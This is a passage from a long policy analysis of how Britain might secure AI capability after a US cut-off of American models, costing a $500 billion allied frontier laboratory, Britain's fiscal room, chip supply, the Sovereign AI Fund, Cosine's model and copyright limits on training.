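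The National Audit Office also found weaknesses. The Taskforce had no common scoring system, which made it harder to compare how it had chosen each vaccine. It had expected to pay up to £294 million per vaccine, but the five contracts cost £580 million on average, about twice as much. The bodies that would vaccinate people had no regular senior representation on its programme board until September. The total cost, including vaccinating people in England and helping other countries, was expected to reach £11.7 billion.

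Britain approved its first Covid vaccine on 2 December 2020 and began using it six days later. The National Audit Office's *The roll out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England* reported that the health service had vaccinated two-thirds of adults in England by 19 July 2021. According to Markson's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns* (2022), the auditors judged the £8.3 billion programme good value, and it was under budget at the time. The King's Fund's *The Covid-19 vaccination programme* (2022) called such a verdict "incredibly rare". About 4% of doses went to waste, compared with the 15% to 20% that planners had expected.

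The state was less good at keeping what it had built. In December 2020 the Taskforce recommended a permanent system for developing and making vaccines. Its report became public only in February 2024, after the government had disbanded the Taskforce (Wise, 2024, *Covid-19 taskforce called for a new national vaccine agency*). An AI programme that broke up after its first model would soon be obsolete.

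### Why a frontier laboratory would be harder

Penney's team had to reproduce a type of weapon that the US had already built and used. Nobody has built AGI, and the best models improve every few months. If a British laboratory started now and took as long as Penney's team did, it would match today's best model in September 2032.

A bomb also remains useful when someone else builds a better one. Britain's first bombs could still have destroyed Soviet cities after the Americans had moved on to hydrogen weapons. But much of a frontier model's value comes from being better than its competitors, which is why Anthropic's customers move to new models so quickly. A fallback is more like the bomb, because a model that can summarise patient records can still do so after Anthropic releases a better one.

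Recruitment was easier in the 1940s because no private company was building bombs and offering scientists millions. Even so, Hinton took far less than ICI had offered him, and Penney gave up a return to university life. Britain's equivalents of the scientists who came home from Los Alamos are the researchers at DeepMind and the American laboratories in London, but these researchers' employers still want to keep them.

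The leading AI teams' knowledge will probably spread to their rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not stop key ideas from leaking, so rival AI teams would stay close behind. This would help Britain while it is behind, but would also make any British lead hard to keep.

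The Vaccine Taskforce is a better guide to buying AI than to developing it. Companies and universities developed the vaccines, and the state chose among them and paid early. A frontier AI programme could not back several candidates in the same way, because dividing its chips among five laboratories would leave each with too few, as South Korea's contest suggests. Buying AI also carries a risk that did not apply to vaccines already delivered to Britain, because an American company can switch off a closed model that Britain has paid to use.

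The Taskforce could also measure its success by the number of doses delivered by a certain date, while the goal of building AGI has no similarly obvious measure. Coleman and Lawrence propose the more practical aim of having enough computing power under British control by the end of this Parliament to keep designated public services, scientific work and security systems running if access to foreign models stops. Officials could switch off the foreign models for a day to test whether they had achieved this.

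Some advocates think historical comparisons understate the problem. Startup Coalition's *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* objects to calling the June cut-off a "Sputnik moment", because missing the space race never stopped British factories from working. The lobby group says the government's AI funds are the right idea but far too small. If AI becomes as essential as the group expects, losing it would do more harm than missing the space race did. That would be a reason for Britain to secure its access to AI, but not necessarily to build a frontier model.

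### Being able to build one

Some countries have taken a cheaper approach to nuclear weapons. Japan has no bomb, but it has the plutonium, engineers and factories to make one fairly quickly. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) recommends an equivalent for Europe, called "AI latency". A permanent national team would practise adapting open-weight models, public bodies would get used to switching suppliers, and governments would agree in advance what kind of disruption should trigger a larger effort. In normal times, the same engineers could also build specialised models for companies and public services.

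This would cost far less than a frontier programme, and Britain already has some of what it needs. The paper suggests expanding the AI Security Institute to do the work, although a separate team would put less strain on the institute's relations with AI companies. The plan also depends on Britain having enough chips before a crisis starts, just as Japan already has plutonium.

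## A $500 billion joint programme and Britain's share of it

Britain could probably afford to pay for a share of a joint frontier laboratory, but not to build one alone. Within a week of the June cut-off, Leicht estimated that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion (£376 billion) over four years to build such a laboratory. Britain would spend about 3% of its national income a year if it paid for everything, or about 0.4% if it paid in proportion to the size of its economy. Chips could be a bigger obstacle than money, because the laboratory would need about 3 million from Nvidia and the US government could ban the sale.

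### Why it would take a coalition

Leicht argues that if the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States cannot be trusted to share it, a country would need its own frontier model at almost any price. He thinks a fast follower would be no substitute. He describes himself as sceptical of both premises, but he thought the evidence increasingly supported them.

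The first premise is harder to establish. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht accepted that discovering a new material a few months early might not matter much if a factory needs two years to start using it. The lead would matter more in an economy where machines did most of the design and manufacturing. The leader could then patent each invention first, learn from each product sooner and stay one version ahead. No economy works like that yet, so the case for spending $500 billion depends on a forecast that one will.

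He gives two reasons why no country could do this alone. Investors outside the United States could not supply enough money, so governments would have to, and he thinks the sum is too large for any one of them. The Americans would also probably try to stop the project, and only a bloc of countries could hope to resist them.

He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely to join at short notice. Europe has the money and the industry but no frontier lab, and Australia could host data centres. He would also invite Britain, for its researchers and its capable state, and Japan and South Korea, which have important parts of the chip industry. But these three depend on American security guarantees, so he doubts that any of them would reliably join.

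### The bill, line by line

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 GW | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computers until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

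The lines add up to roughly $500 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

The largest budget line comes to $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the building that houses it. Bristol paid about $55,000 per chip for Isambard-AI. Leicht expects the coalition to pay extra because it has little experience of building on this scale and would be entering a crowded market. His price therefore seems reasonable for the Blackwell chips he had in mind. A coalition that took a year or two to form would probably buy newer chips, which do more work but cost more.

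Together, the chips, data centres and rented computers would cost an average of $75 billion to $81 billion a year. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its existing commitments in the year to September 2027. Leicht has therefore estimated the cost of a laboratory about as large as Anthropic will be next year, but the project would still be under construction in 2030.

The $25 billion for rented computers would cover the original Colossus 1 rent for 20 months. Leicht also wants governments to take their public supercomputers away from scientists and lend them to the project, which in Britain would mean Isambard-AI. He hoped this would soon give researchers more computing power for experiments than a major frontier lab has. That already looks too optimistic, because Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter and at that rate would spend $25 billion in under eight months.

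Another $25 billion would buy about half of the coalition's existing AI industry, including companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Leicht would keep their staff, data and technology but break up the organisations, because he thinks top researchers would not join a continuation of companies that have fallen behind.

The staff costs contain a mistake. Leicht allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, each earning $5 million to $8 million a year for four years. That comes to:

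150 × $5 million × 4 = $3.0 billion

150 × $8 million × 4 = $4.8 billion

To spend $10 billion on senior researchers, he would have to pay them nearly $17 million a year each or hire more than 300 of them. The other staff costs are $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would give up by leaving their employers. If the senior researchers cost $4.8 billion, the staff total is $57.3 billion instead of $65 billion. The difference is only about 1.5% of the programme's total cost.

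The $40 billion is a much bigger uncertainty. It implies $3.3 million a year for each of the 3,000, about five times the estimated average at DeepMind in London. Leicht sets it this high because the project would have to pay in cash what American labs pay in shares. He wants most of these people to come from frontier labs because they know unpublished methods. But he warns that recruiting people for this knowledge may not work for much longer, since the labs increasingly keep secrets from their own staff.

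The electricity budget looks too low. Leicht allows $3 billion for running costs and $10 billion for power stations and the grid. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 5 GW for a year would cost:

5 million kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 = $4.4 billion

His $3 billion would cover about eight months at full power. It might be enough if most of the data centres opened near the end of the four years, but the researchers would have to manage without them until then.

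The $80 billion for political support is the second-largest item and the hardest to check. It would cover cheaper electricity for industry, money for regions that host data centres, and "AI dividends" for people who lose out. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes", though he thinks governments could defend many of the payments on other grounds.

### A company that governments own

The laboratory would be a company, with a few founders in charge and teams in several cities. Leicht would choose the founders mainly for their research judgement and their ability to build a large organisation quickly. Governments would provide most of the money and own most of the shares, much as European governments once backed the aircraft maker Airbus. Member governments could not withdraw their money early, but they could sell some of their shares to private investors if the company succeeded.

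Each government would appoint a "czar", a minister or senior official with a team of specialists, to deal with the company. Leicht models these teams on the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The czars would explain each side to the other and keep the rest of government out of technical decisions. This is a sensible answer to the slowness of public bodies, but parliaments would have to hand hundreds of billions to a few very well-paid founders and then leave them alone, which they might stop doing after the first failed training run.

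Leicht expects a rough first model, some months behind the leaders, within months of the first data centres opening. If things go well, the company might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. xAI is an encouraging precedent. Musk founded it in 2023, and its Grok 4 model was among the world's best when it came out in July 2025. But Musk did not have to reach agreement with other governments, and within a year of Grok 4's release xAI was renting its computers to Anthropic.

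The company would have to keep spending after it reached the frontier because, by Leicht's own account, a frontier model "helps for about three months". The money would have to come from customers or more public funding. Coalition governments would be the first customers, and he thinks they might have to push private firms to use the model even when American ones were available. If the model was worse than the American ones, those firms would be less productive than their American competitors.

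Governments might eventually get their money back. Their shares would be worth what they had paid if the company ended up worth $500 billion, a third of Anthropic's value at flotation. But investors value Anthropic mainly for its fast-growing sales, and the joint company would have had no sales for most of its first four years.

### What Britain would pay

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the independent body that checks the government's finances. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), which it published with the October Budget, the government will borrow £133 billion this year, or 4.2% of national income. That implies a national income of:

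£133 billion ÷ 0.042 = £3.17 trillion, or about $4.2 trillion

To work out a fair share for Britain, one also needs the size of the other economies. In round numbers, the EU's is $21 trillion, Canada's $2.3 trillion and Australia's $1.9 trillion:

4.2 ÷ (21 + 2.3 + 1.9 + 4.2) = 14%

If Japan and South Korea joined as well, Britain's share would fall to about 12%.

The table compares the programme's full cost and Britain's 14% share with existing public spending. Total public spending was £1,365.6 billion in 2025–26, according to Financial News' *Public spending rises 5.8% to £1,365.6bn as debt interest falls* (2026). The defence and research figures are from government plans made before the October Budget, which allocated about £62 billion to defence in 2025–26 and £86 billion to research over the four years to 2029–30.

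| | Britain alone | A 14% share |
|---|---|---|
| Total over four years | £376 billion | £54 billion |
| Cost per year | £94 billion | £13 billion |
| As a share of national income | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| As a share of public spending | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| Compared with the defence budget | One and a half times as much | A little over a fifth |
| Compared with the research budget | More than four times as much | Just under two-thirds |

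Britain would not need every item if it acted alone. It would have fewer voters and industries to win over, for example. But even without the $80 billion for political support, the project would cost £79 billion a year, or 2.5% of national income.

The government has set itself two fiscal rules, which HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) calls the stability rule and the investment rule. Under the stability rule, taxes and other income must cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The government expects to meet it with £15 billion to spare. Under the investment rule, the state's debts, minus financial assets such as loans and shares, must be falling as a share of national income that year. The margin on the investment rule is £24 billion.

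Britain could not pay for the whole project and keep these rules. If ministers borrowed £94 billion for it in 2029–30, they would miss the investment rule by about £70 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, a debt of £376 billion would cost £19 billion a year, more than the £15 billion margin on the stability rule. The OBR reports that ten-year borrowing costs have varied between about 4.5% and 5.5% since March.

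A 14% share would fit within both rules. It would use just over half of the margin under the investment rule. Interest and Britain's part of the political payments would together cost about £5 billion a year, a third of the margin under the stability rule. The share would take roughly the same proportion of national income as the Manhattan Project did, so a democracy has spent this large a share of its income before, although the United States was at war.

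But the margins are unreliable. Since 2010, the OBR's three-year forecasts of borrowing have typically been wrong by about £34 billion, and it puts the chance of meeting the stability rule at only 56%. Ministers have also promised to raise defence spending to 3.5% of national income by 2035. An AI laboratory would have to compete for money with the armed forces, the health service and social care.

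Ministers might try to make the project look cheaper by treating it as an investment. Under the investment rule, shares in the company would count as an asset, so buying them would not worsen the figures as long as they kept their value. But official statisticians already record asset losses at some public investment bodies as capital spending, and would probably do the same here. Most of the company's money would go on chips that lose value quickly.

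Leicht compares the cost with the special debt packages Germany has agreed. Germany's 2025 infrastructure fund was €500 billion, but it will be spent over 12 years. Germany also started with far less debt than Britain, whose net debt is about 96% of national income.

### Three million American chips

The project would start with American chips, which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC mostly makes. Leicht told Reed that there were not even 3 million such chips for sale, so the coalition would have to offer Nvidia enough to buy out other customers' orders. He considers this the easy part, because Nvidia likes having many different customers.

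Getting the US government to allow the sale would be harder. Chips are physical goods that one American company sells and ships abroad, so the Commerce Department could treat their sale as an export without the kind of doubtful legal argument it needed in June to treat a conversation with Fable as one. Leicht finds it hard to imagine that officials who feared Fable's hacking skills would let other countries buy the means to build their own version.

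According to Leicht, one reason the United States allows some chip sales to China is that a ban could push China to develop better chips of its own. Europe is much further from doing so, which gives the United States less reason to keep supplying it, and the Americans could end up refusing chips to allies while selling them to China.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the US cut off the supply of chips, the coalition would withhold things that American AI companies need. The most important are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the tiny patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The coalition could also restrict raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. The main target would be Nvidia, which would have nothing to sell if chip factories could not make its designs. Leicht hopes the threat would lead Nvidia to lobby for the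 project in Washington.

This could work for a while, since the coalition would only be asking the Americans to go on selling something they already sell. But an embargo would hurt the coalition sooner than the Americans. The joint laboratory would be short of chips almost immediately, while TSMC's factories could keep making them with the EUV machines they already have, though they would eventually need spare parts and servicing. The laboratory's chips also come from those factories, so damaging them would damage the project. ASML depends on American suppliers too, including for the light source in its EUV machines.

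The threat would also weaken as the project improved. Leicht assumes that the Americans would tolerate a European laboratory as long as they did not take it seriously. Once it came close to the frontier, they would have to take it seriously, and it would still need new chips every year.

The project would also start without AI agents of its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones. Leicht suggests trying OpenAI, or offering to run the agents on the project's own computers to make the deal more attractive. He told Reed that researchers who moved to Europe and lost these tools would be "pretty annoyed" and work much more slowly.

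### Whether the coalition would hold

American officials could also break up the coalition by making one member a better offer. Leicht gives the example of the United States promising Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls, which he doubts Britain would refuse. By accepting, Britain would get much of what it wanted from the project without paying for it. Ministers might even announce that they were considering joining just to get the offer.

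To prevent this, Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably at the start. That would discourage them from leaving, but it would also make countries more reluctant to join. Britain would have to commit most of its £54 billion before knowing whether the Americans would allow the chip sales. He also offers a cheaper membership, in which a country pays for guaranteed access to the models but does not get a full vote. This might suit Britain better because it would lose less if the project failed, though other governments would decide what the laboratory built.

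The Americans could also retaliate in areas unrelated to AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and told Reed that no clever AI policy could solve this problem. Britain is more exposed than most potential members because its nuclear submarines carry American missiles and its intelligence agencies work closely with their American counterparts.

Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the project's cost, so at that rate it would already cost about $600 billion. Britain's 14% share would now be about £16 billion a year instead of £13 billion. If governments waited until 2028 to see how South Korea's smaller project turned out, the total would be well over $800 billion. Even this may be too low, because adding $200 billion a year raises the cost by only 40% in the first year, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing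 fourfold a year.

### Bargaining before building

A cheaper plan uses the same coalition to get access to American models. Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that allied countries first pool what American AI companies need from them and negotiate together, and build a laboratory only if this fails.

The obvious objection is that Europe already has ASML and has gained almost nothing from it. As guywj concedes, controlling the only source of EUV machines has brought the Netherlands more American pressure, because the United States can always retaliate over security, finance or trade. The reply is that a larger group would have more to bargain with, including South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and German industrial data. These examples come from a list by Judith Dada, who wrote about the cut-off in *The Economist*.

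Britain's contribution on that list is talent and expertise in security, which gives it little bargaining power. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence for a machine, but the British government cannot order researchers to stop working for Anthropic in London. It could withdraw the AI Security Institute's help with testing, though the White House was prepared to go without some of it in September.

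The United Arab Emirates shows the benefits and limits of bargaining. It used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and Chatham House cites it as a country that won real concessions in return for siding with the United States. But the June order still barred Emiratis, like all other foreigners, from Fable.

The bargaining plan could fail in the same way as the laboratory, with the Americans picking off one member after another, but the failure would cost far less. It would not be free, though, if Leicht is right about the price of delay. Suppose that negotiations take a year, which raises the cost of the laboratory from $600 billion to $800 billion, and that they have a probability p of making the laboratory unnecessary. Ignoring the cost of the talks themselves, negotiating first has the same expected cost as building immediately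 when:

(1 − p) × $800 billion = $600 billion, so p = 25%

Negotiating first is cheaper if the talks have a better than 25% chance of success. This assumes that the coalition would build the laboratory if the talks failed, and that losing a year would do no other harm. Someone who thinks the next year of AI progress will be decisive would reject the second assumption.

Negotiating first would also test the coercion shield, because both plans rely on the same threats. If threatening to withhold EUV machines failed to get the allies access to American models, it might not protect their supply of chips either. Leicht could reply that he would be asking for less, since the US government already lets Nvidia sell chips to Europe. But the allies would still be better off finding out that the threat was empty before they paid for the laboratory.

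### Less ambitious ways of sharing

Other ideas for joint development are much vaguer. One early idea was Hogarth's hope that DeepMind might become an international non-profit. Chatham House reports growing interest in a jointly governed model, also patterned on Airbus, but doesn't expect the EU to become a leader at the frontier. It recommends that countries buy computing power together, build shared models for particular fields and agree common rules for government purchases. It also thinks small groups of similar countries may cooperate more easily than the whole EU.

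Britain could do these things without giving the United States much reason to object. They would not produce a frontier model, but a shared reserve of computers, for example, could run fallback models for several countries, which would share the cost.

### A plan or a proof that it cannot work

Leicht says his essay can be read as a plan or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that shows an idea to be impossible by spelling out what it would involve. He leans towards the second reading and writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share, since the project has no clear way of earning the money back. He would prefer countries to make themselves useful to the American AI industry and negotiate access in return.

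guywj objects that such a gloomy conclusion could become an excuse for doing nothing. The figures are also less bleak than Leicht's tone suggests. The rich democracies could find $500 billion, and Britain's share would be less than a quarter of its defence spending. It is much harder to see how they would get 3 million chips from a country that did not want them to succeed, or why Britain would stay in the coalition once the Americans offered it a private deal.

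## A smaller British model: current funding and proposals

The British government is paying for parts of a smaller national AI effort, but by early December 2026 it had not commissioned a model of its own. Its Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in start-ups and gives them time on public supercomputers. One of these start-ups, Cosine, is trying to build a British model. In November the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) proposed a medium-sized public model. For many public services, though, a fallback could use existing open-weight models and would need surprisingly few chips. The case for training a new model in Britain depends mainly on how much ministers distrust foreign ones.

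### What the Sovereign AI Fund offers

The £500 million fund works like a venture capital firm that can also offer government support. Companies it invests in get visa decisions within a working day, and start-ups can get up to 1 million free GPU hours each on the AIRR, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Of the first six companies to receive computing time, in April 2026, only Cosine was trying to build a national model. Most were working on specialised problems, such as Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases, and Twig Bio, which designs microbes for manufacturing. Cursive, founded by former DeepMind staff, wants to build agents that keep learning as people use them.

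Some of the six gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments. This seems a fair exchange, because the public supplies chips while a company is young and gets a chance to buy shares if its work goes well.

It is less clear how much control Britain gets for its money. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, reported from freedom of information disclosures that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned. That hardly matters if the aim is to create jobs in London, but it would matter in a dispute with Washington, because American owners have to obey orders from the US government. According to Computer Weekly, the British cloud company Civo told Parliament that the US Cloud Act lets American authorities request data from any provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the data is held. Civo competes with American cloud providers, so it has a commercial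 interest in raising this concern.

### What a million GPU hours can train

With the same assumptions as for the frontier training run on Isambard-AI (10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 40% of them useful), the largest grant provides:

1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations

The whole of Isambard-AI would take about a week to supply this, at a cost to the public of about £1.1 million. A start-up could use it to train a model with 24 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

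6 × 24 billion × 10 trillion = 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3's final run, under a quarter of what the Swiss used for Apertus, and about 1/350 of the estimate for Grok 4. It would also leave nothing for experiments.

The grant would go much further if the company started with someone else's model. Suppose it took an open-weight model of V3's design, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, and trained it on another 200 billion tokens of specialised text:

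6 × 37 billion × 200 billion = 4.4 × 10²² operations

This would take about 31,000 GPU hours, or 3% of the grant. Reinforcement learning would take more, but DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning V3 into R1, which at $2 per GPU hour is about 147,000 hours, or 15% of the grant. A million GPU hours is therefore a generous allowance for adapting a model but a very small one for training a new model from scratch.

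### Ineffable Intelligence and a different method

The fund's investment in Ineffable Intelligence is a bet that the leading companies' method of training AI mainly on human writing has limits. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at Go. A successor, AlphaZero, learned Go and chess entirely by playing against itself. Silver wants to build more general systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

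If he succeeds, Britain will have a stake in a company that did not need to repeat everything Anthropic has done. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, reported that other British researchers, at CETaS, also argued in April that future breakthroughs were unlikely to come from scale alone and would combine several techniques.

But learning from experience is much easier in a board game than in most jobs. A computer can play millions of games of Go, and the rules always determine who won. Nobody can run a million trial versions of a hospital or a law firm, so Silver's team will need realistic simulations and reliable ways of scoring what happens in them. The method also needs many chips. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's just to generate its practice games. The leading companies already do a lot of reinforcement learning, so they could probably copy a breakthrough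 quickly once they knew it worked.

Investing in Ineffable is still a reasonable use of public money, because a small chance of a new method may be worth more to Britain than a near certainty of a model like Apertus. But owning shares in the company does not entitle ministers to use its models as a fallback.

### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine announced its model, Lumen Sovereign, on 8 June, four days before the American cut-off. Eleven organisations have signed memorandums of understanding to help shape it. Besides BT, HSBC and BAE, they include Lloyds, NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group and the defence company Babcock, according to Constantin. A memorandum of understanding is usually much weaker than a promise to buy, but Cosine has access to potential customers who can tell it what they need, which the Swiss universities largely lacked.

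Cosine does not appear to have published its model's size, training data or test results by early December, so outsiders cannot yet judge it. The company calls it Britain's first sovereign frontier model. The word "frontier" is marketing unless Cosine has bought far more computing elsewhere, because its public grant of 1 million GPU hours is too small to train anything close to the frontier.

A British model may not need to be at the frontier to be useful. Cosine's software runs on a customer's own machines with no outside connection, and its co-founder Yang Li says it trains on the old code behind Britain's most sensitive systems. American companies are unlikely to have that code. A modest model trained on a navy's software could well maintain it better than a much stronger model that wasn't trained on it, or that the navy isn't allowed to connect to its systems.

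Cosine also has a rival for the title of first sovereign British model. Civo's *The UK’s first sovereign LLMs are here. Why this partnership matters* claims it for Jupiter, a large open-source model that Civo is promoting with the start-up Locai Labs. This is an advertisement, and it evidently uses "sovereign" as a selling point.

### Inmos and ICL

Ministers often point out that the state has backed British technology before. In *24 Months*, an essay she wrote as technology secretary, Kendall praised the Callaghan government for investing in Inmos, a chip company with its headquarters in Bristol and a factory in Newport. She credits this "brave procurement decision" with leading to the Bristol AI chip company Graphcore, Isambard-AI and the Welsh semiconductor industry. Former Inmos staff also helped build Arm, whose chip designs are in 99% of smartphones.

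Inmos, though, was an investment, not a procurement decision. From 1978 the National Enterprise Board, a state body that bought shares in companies, committed £50 million to it. In today's money that is somewhat less than the Sovereign AI Fund, but it all went to one firm. Inmos designed the transputer, a processor meant to work in large groups, much as AI chips do now, but never came close to rivalling Intel. The Thatcher government sold its stake in 1984 to the British company Thorn EMI, which sold Inmos to a Franco-Italian competitor five years later.

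Kendall is right that the engineers mattered more than the company. But Arm's first chip came from Acorn, a Cambridge firm whose early success owed a lot to another public decision. The BBC had chosen Acorn to make the computer for its educational programmes, and the government helped schools to buy it. Japan's SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and Graphcore in 2024. Both companies are successes if the aim is skilled jobs in Britain, but not if the aim is technology that nobody abroad can control.

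ICL, a computer maker, is a better precedent for a national champion. The Wilson government arranged the merger that created it in 1968, took a stake of about 10% and expected it to compete with the American company IBM. Government departments favoured ICL's machines for more than a decade. Even so, ICL was in such trouble by 1981 that the Thatcher government had to guarantee £200 million of its loans. The company came to rely on Fujitsu of Japan for chips, and Fujitsu bought 80% of it in 1990.

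Public orders gave ICL a steady income, but public buyers were slow to switch when other companies had something better. Cosine and its supporters now want procurement guarantees. A safer version would guarantee British companies a trial but let hospitals or the armed forces reject the product afterwards.

### A public model by late 2027

CETaS made the most direct proposal for a British model, calling for a medium-sized open-weight one with the first build in late 2027. If "medium-sized" means about 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the final training run would take 4.2 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI and cost the public about £4.6 million. If experiments and reinforcement learning cost another ten times that, the total would be about £51 million, before salaries and data.

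The fund could therefore afford it. Computing time would be harder to find, because 46 million GPU hours is almost all that Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The project would have to displace most of the machine's thousand research projects or wait for the new supercomputers.

A model released in late 2027 and a year behind the leaders would be about as good as Fable 5.2. That would make it a very capable fallback and a much better result than the Swiss achieved with public money. But if Chinese and American developers keep publishing open-weight models, there will probably be better ones to download by then.

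### An open-source laboratory instead

*The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, says that building a "sovereign" equivalent would be a mistake, because Britain lacks the scale and capital to lead at the frontier and does not need to. It instead proposes a UK Open-Source AI Lab, which would grow out of the Incubator for AI, the government's existing team of software developers.

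The laboratory would adapt open-weight models for fields such as health, prepare British data for training and write tools that departments could share. It would also maintain some of the free software that other AI systems depend on. Ukraine has taken a similar approach, basing its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma, according to a longer paper from the Tony Blair Institute. Britain could probably also accept a foreign starting point for a "sovereign" model, since Ukraine has done so while at war.

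The plan's main weakness is that it relies on others to keep publishing good models. The institute wrote in March that open models were "rapidly catching up" with closed ones, but the average gap has since looked fairly steady at four or five months. The institute argues that open models would still be useful if the gap grew, because many jobs need a small, specialised model. That is true of its own example, sorting telescope data, but less so of defending a bank.

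The government has moved a little way in this direction. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reported that Narayan announced funding in June to give open-source developers access to computers. Researchers at ai@cam had recommended going further by connecting open-source development with public computers and with public bodies that would use the results.

### The £20 billion letter

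In September a group of companies asked Burnham and Narayan for much more: at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment, according to *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026). Most of their demands concern data centres, power, networks and computing for the government, the armed forces and important industries. They also want financial backing for models developed in Britain and a faster way for the government to buy British AI.

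Spread evenly, this would be £4 billion a year, or 0.13% of national income, a slightly smaller share than the Attlee government probably spent on the atomic bomb. It is little more than a quarter of what Anthropic was spending on research in the first half of 2026, so it would not be enough to match the frontier even if all of it went on one model. It could pay for a great deal of fallback capacity if it were spent on infrastructure.

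The companies that signed would also receive much of the money. Cosine develops models, BT runs networks, and HPE built Isambard-AI and would hope to build its successors. Kainos and Sopra Steria sell IT services to the government. They know public contracts and may be right about the amount, but £20 billion is an opening request from suppliers, not an independent estimate of what Britain needs.

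The proposals also differ in their aims. Kainos' *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?* treats a flagship British model more as a symbol than a capability. It proposes concentrating on "assured access" to secure computers in Britain, with spare capacity for emergencies, and accepts that the chips will come from abroad.

### The science advisers' letter

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, recommended a more modest start in a July letter to Narayan that became public only on 19 October. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reports that the Council wants a map of Britain's AI infrastructure and a single official to coordinate investment decisions. Ministers would then decide which technologies Britain should develop and where "dependence is acceptable". The Commons committee had asked for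 something similar that same month.

The Council also suggested trying out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, and setting aside supercomputer time for the trials. It asked ministers to consider the Turing Institute's proposal for an open-source British model, presumably an earlier version of the CETaS plan.

The trials are probably the best idea in any of these documents. They would be cheap and would show within months, before ministers spent £20 billion, whether a British model could do a particular job as well as a free foreign one.

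Any large programme would need money from the next Spending Review. In *Prepare or decline*, published on 30 November, Kendall (2026) urged Burnham to use the review to make AI a top priority and wrote that this "has not been the case so far".

### Training data and copyright

Training a model in Britain would raise a legal problem that downloading one largely avoids. Training involves copying text, and copying a copyrighted work requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Since 2014 British law has let people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change this and, in Kainos' words, "failed to bring much-needed clarity". In March 2026 ministers dropped their preference for letting developers use any work whose owner had not opted out, but did not choose an alternative. The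 2014 exception therefore still appears to be the law.

A university could probably rely on that exception to train a research model on Isambard-AI. Cosine could not, because it is building a product for banks and defence companies. A public body training a model for everyday use in hospitals would have a doubtful claim to it, because that is hardly research.

Someone who downloads a foreign model is in a better legal position. In November 2025 the High Court ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, a London company whose model generates images. The judge held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. Unless a higher court disagrees, a British hospital can probably use a foreign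 model trained without permission on British books, even though a British company could not lawfully train the same model in Bristol.

This gives British developers another reason to start from open-weight models, although they would still need permission for any copyrighted text they added. To train from scratch, they would have to collect text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including most government publications, and pay for much of the rest. The Swiss left out websites that had objected to AI training, but a British company needs permission even from those that have not objected. At the price South Korea expects to pay for high-quality text, 10 trillion tokens would cost about £4.4 billion, nearly nine times the Sovereign AI Fund. Buying that much would not make sense, but training on less text or worse text would weaken the model.

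Parliament could widen the exception to cover public-service models. Authors and musicians would object, as they did to the opt-out plan, and they would have a fair point if companies such as Cosine could then sell the results.

### Useless if access is cut, needless if it is not

Leicht, who costed the $500 billion coalition, argues against building a follower. If Britain keeps its access to American models, nobody will want a worse one. If it loses access, foreign competitors with the best models will beat British companies even if they have a second-best substitute.

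*Against Comparative Advantage* argues the opposite. Its author was a member of the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and helped decide that BritGPT was "not a good use of taxpayer money". The essay still treats access to American frontier models as the priority, but argues that countries like Britain should have state-backed laboratories that build on the best open models. The laboratories would provide an "always-on fallback" and save other domestic companies some of the cost of developing specialised systems.

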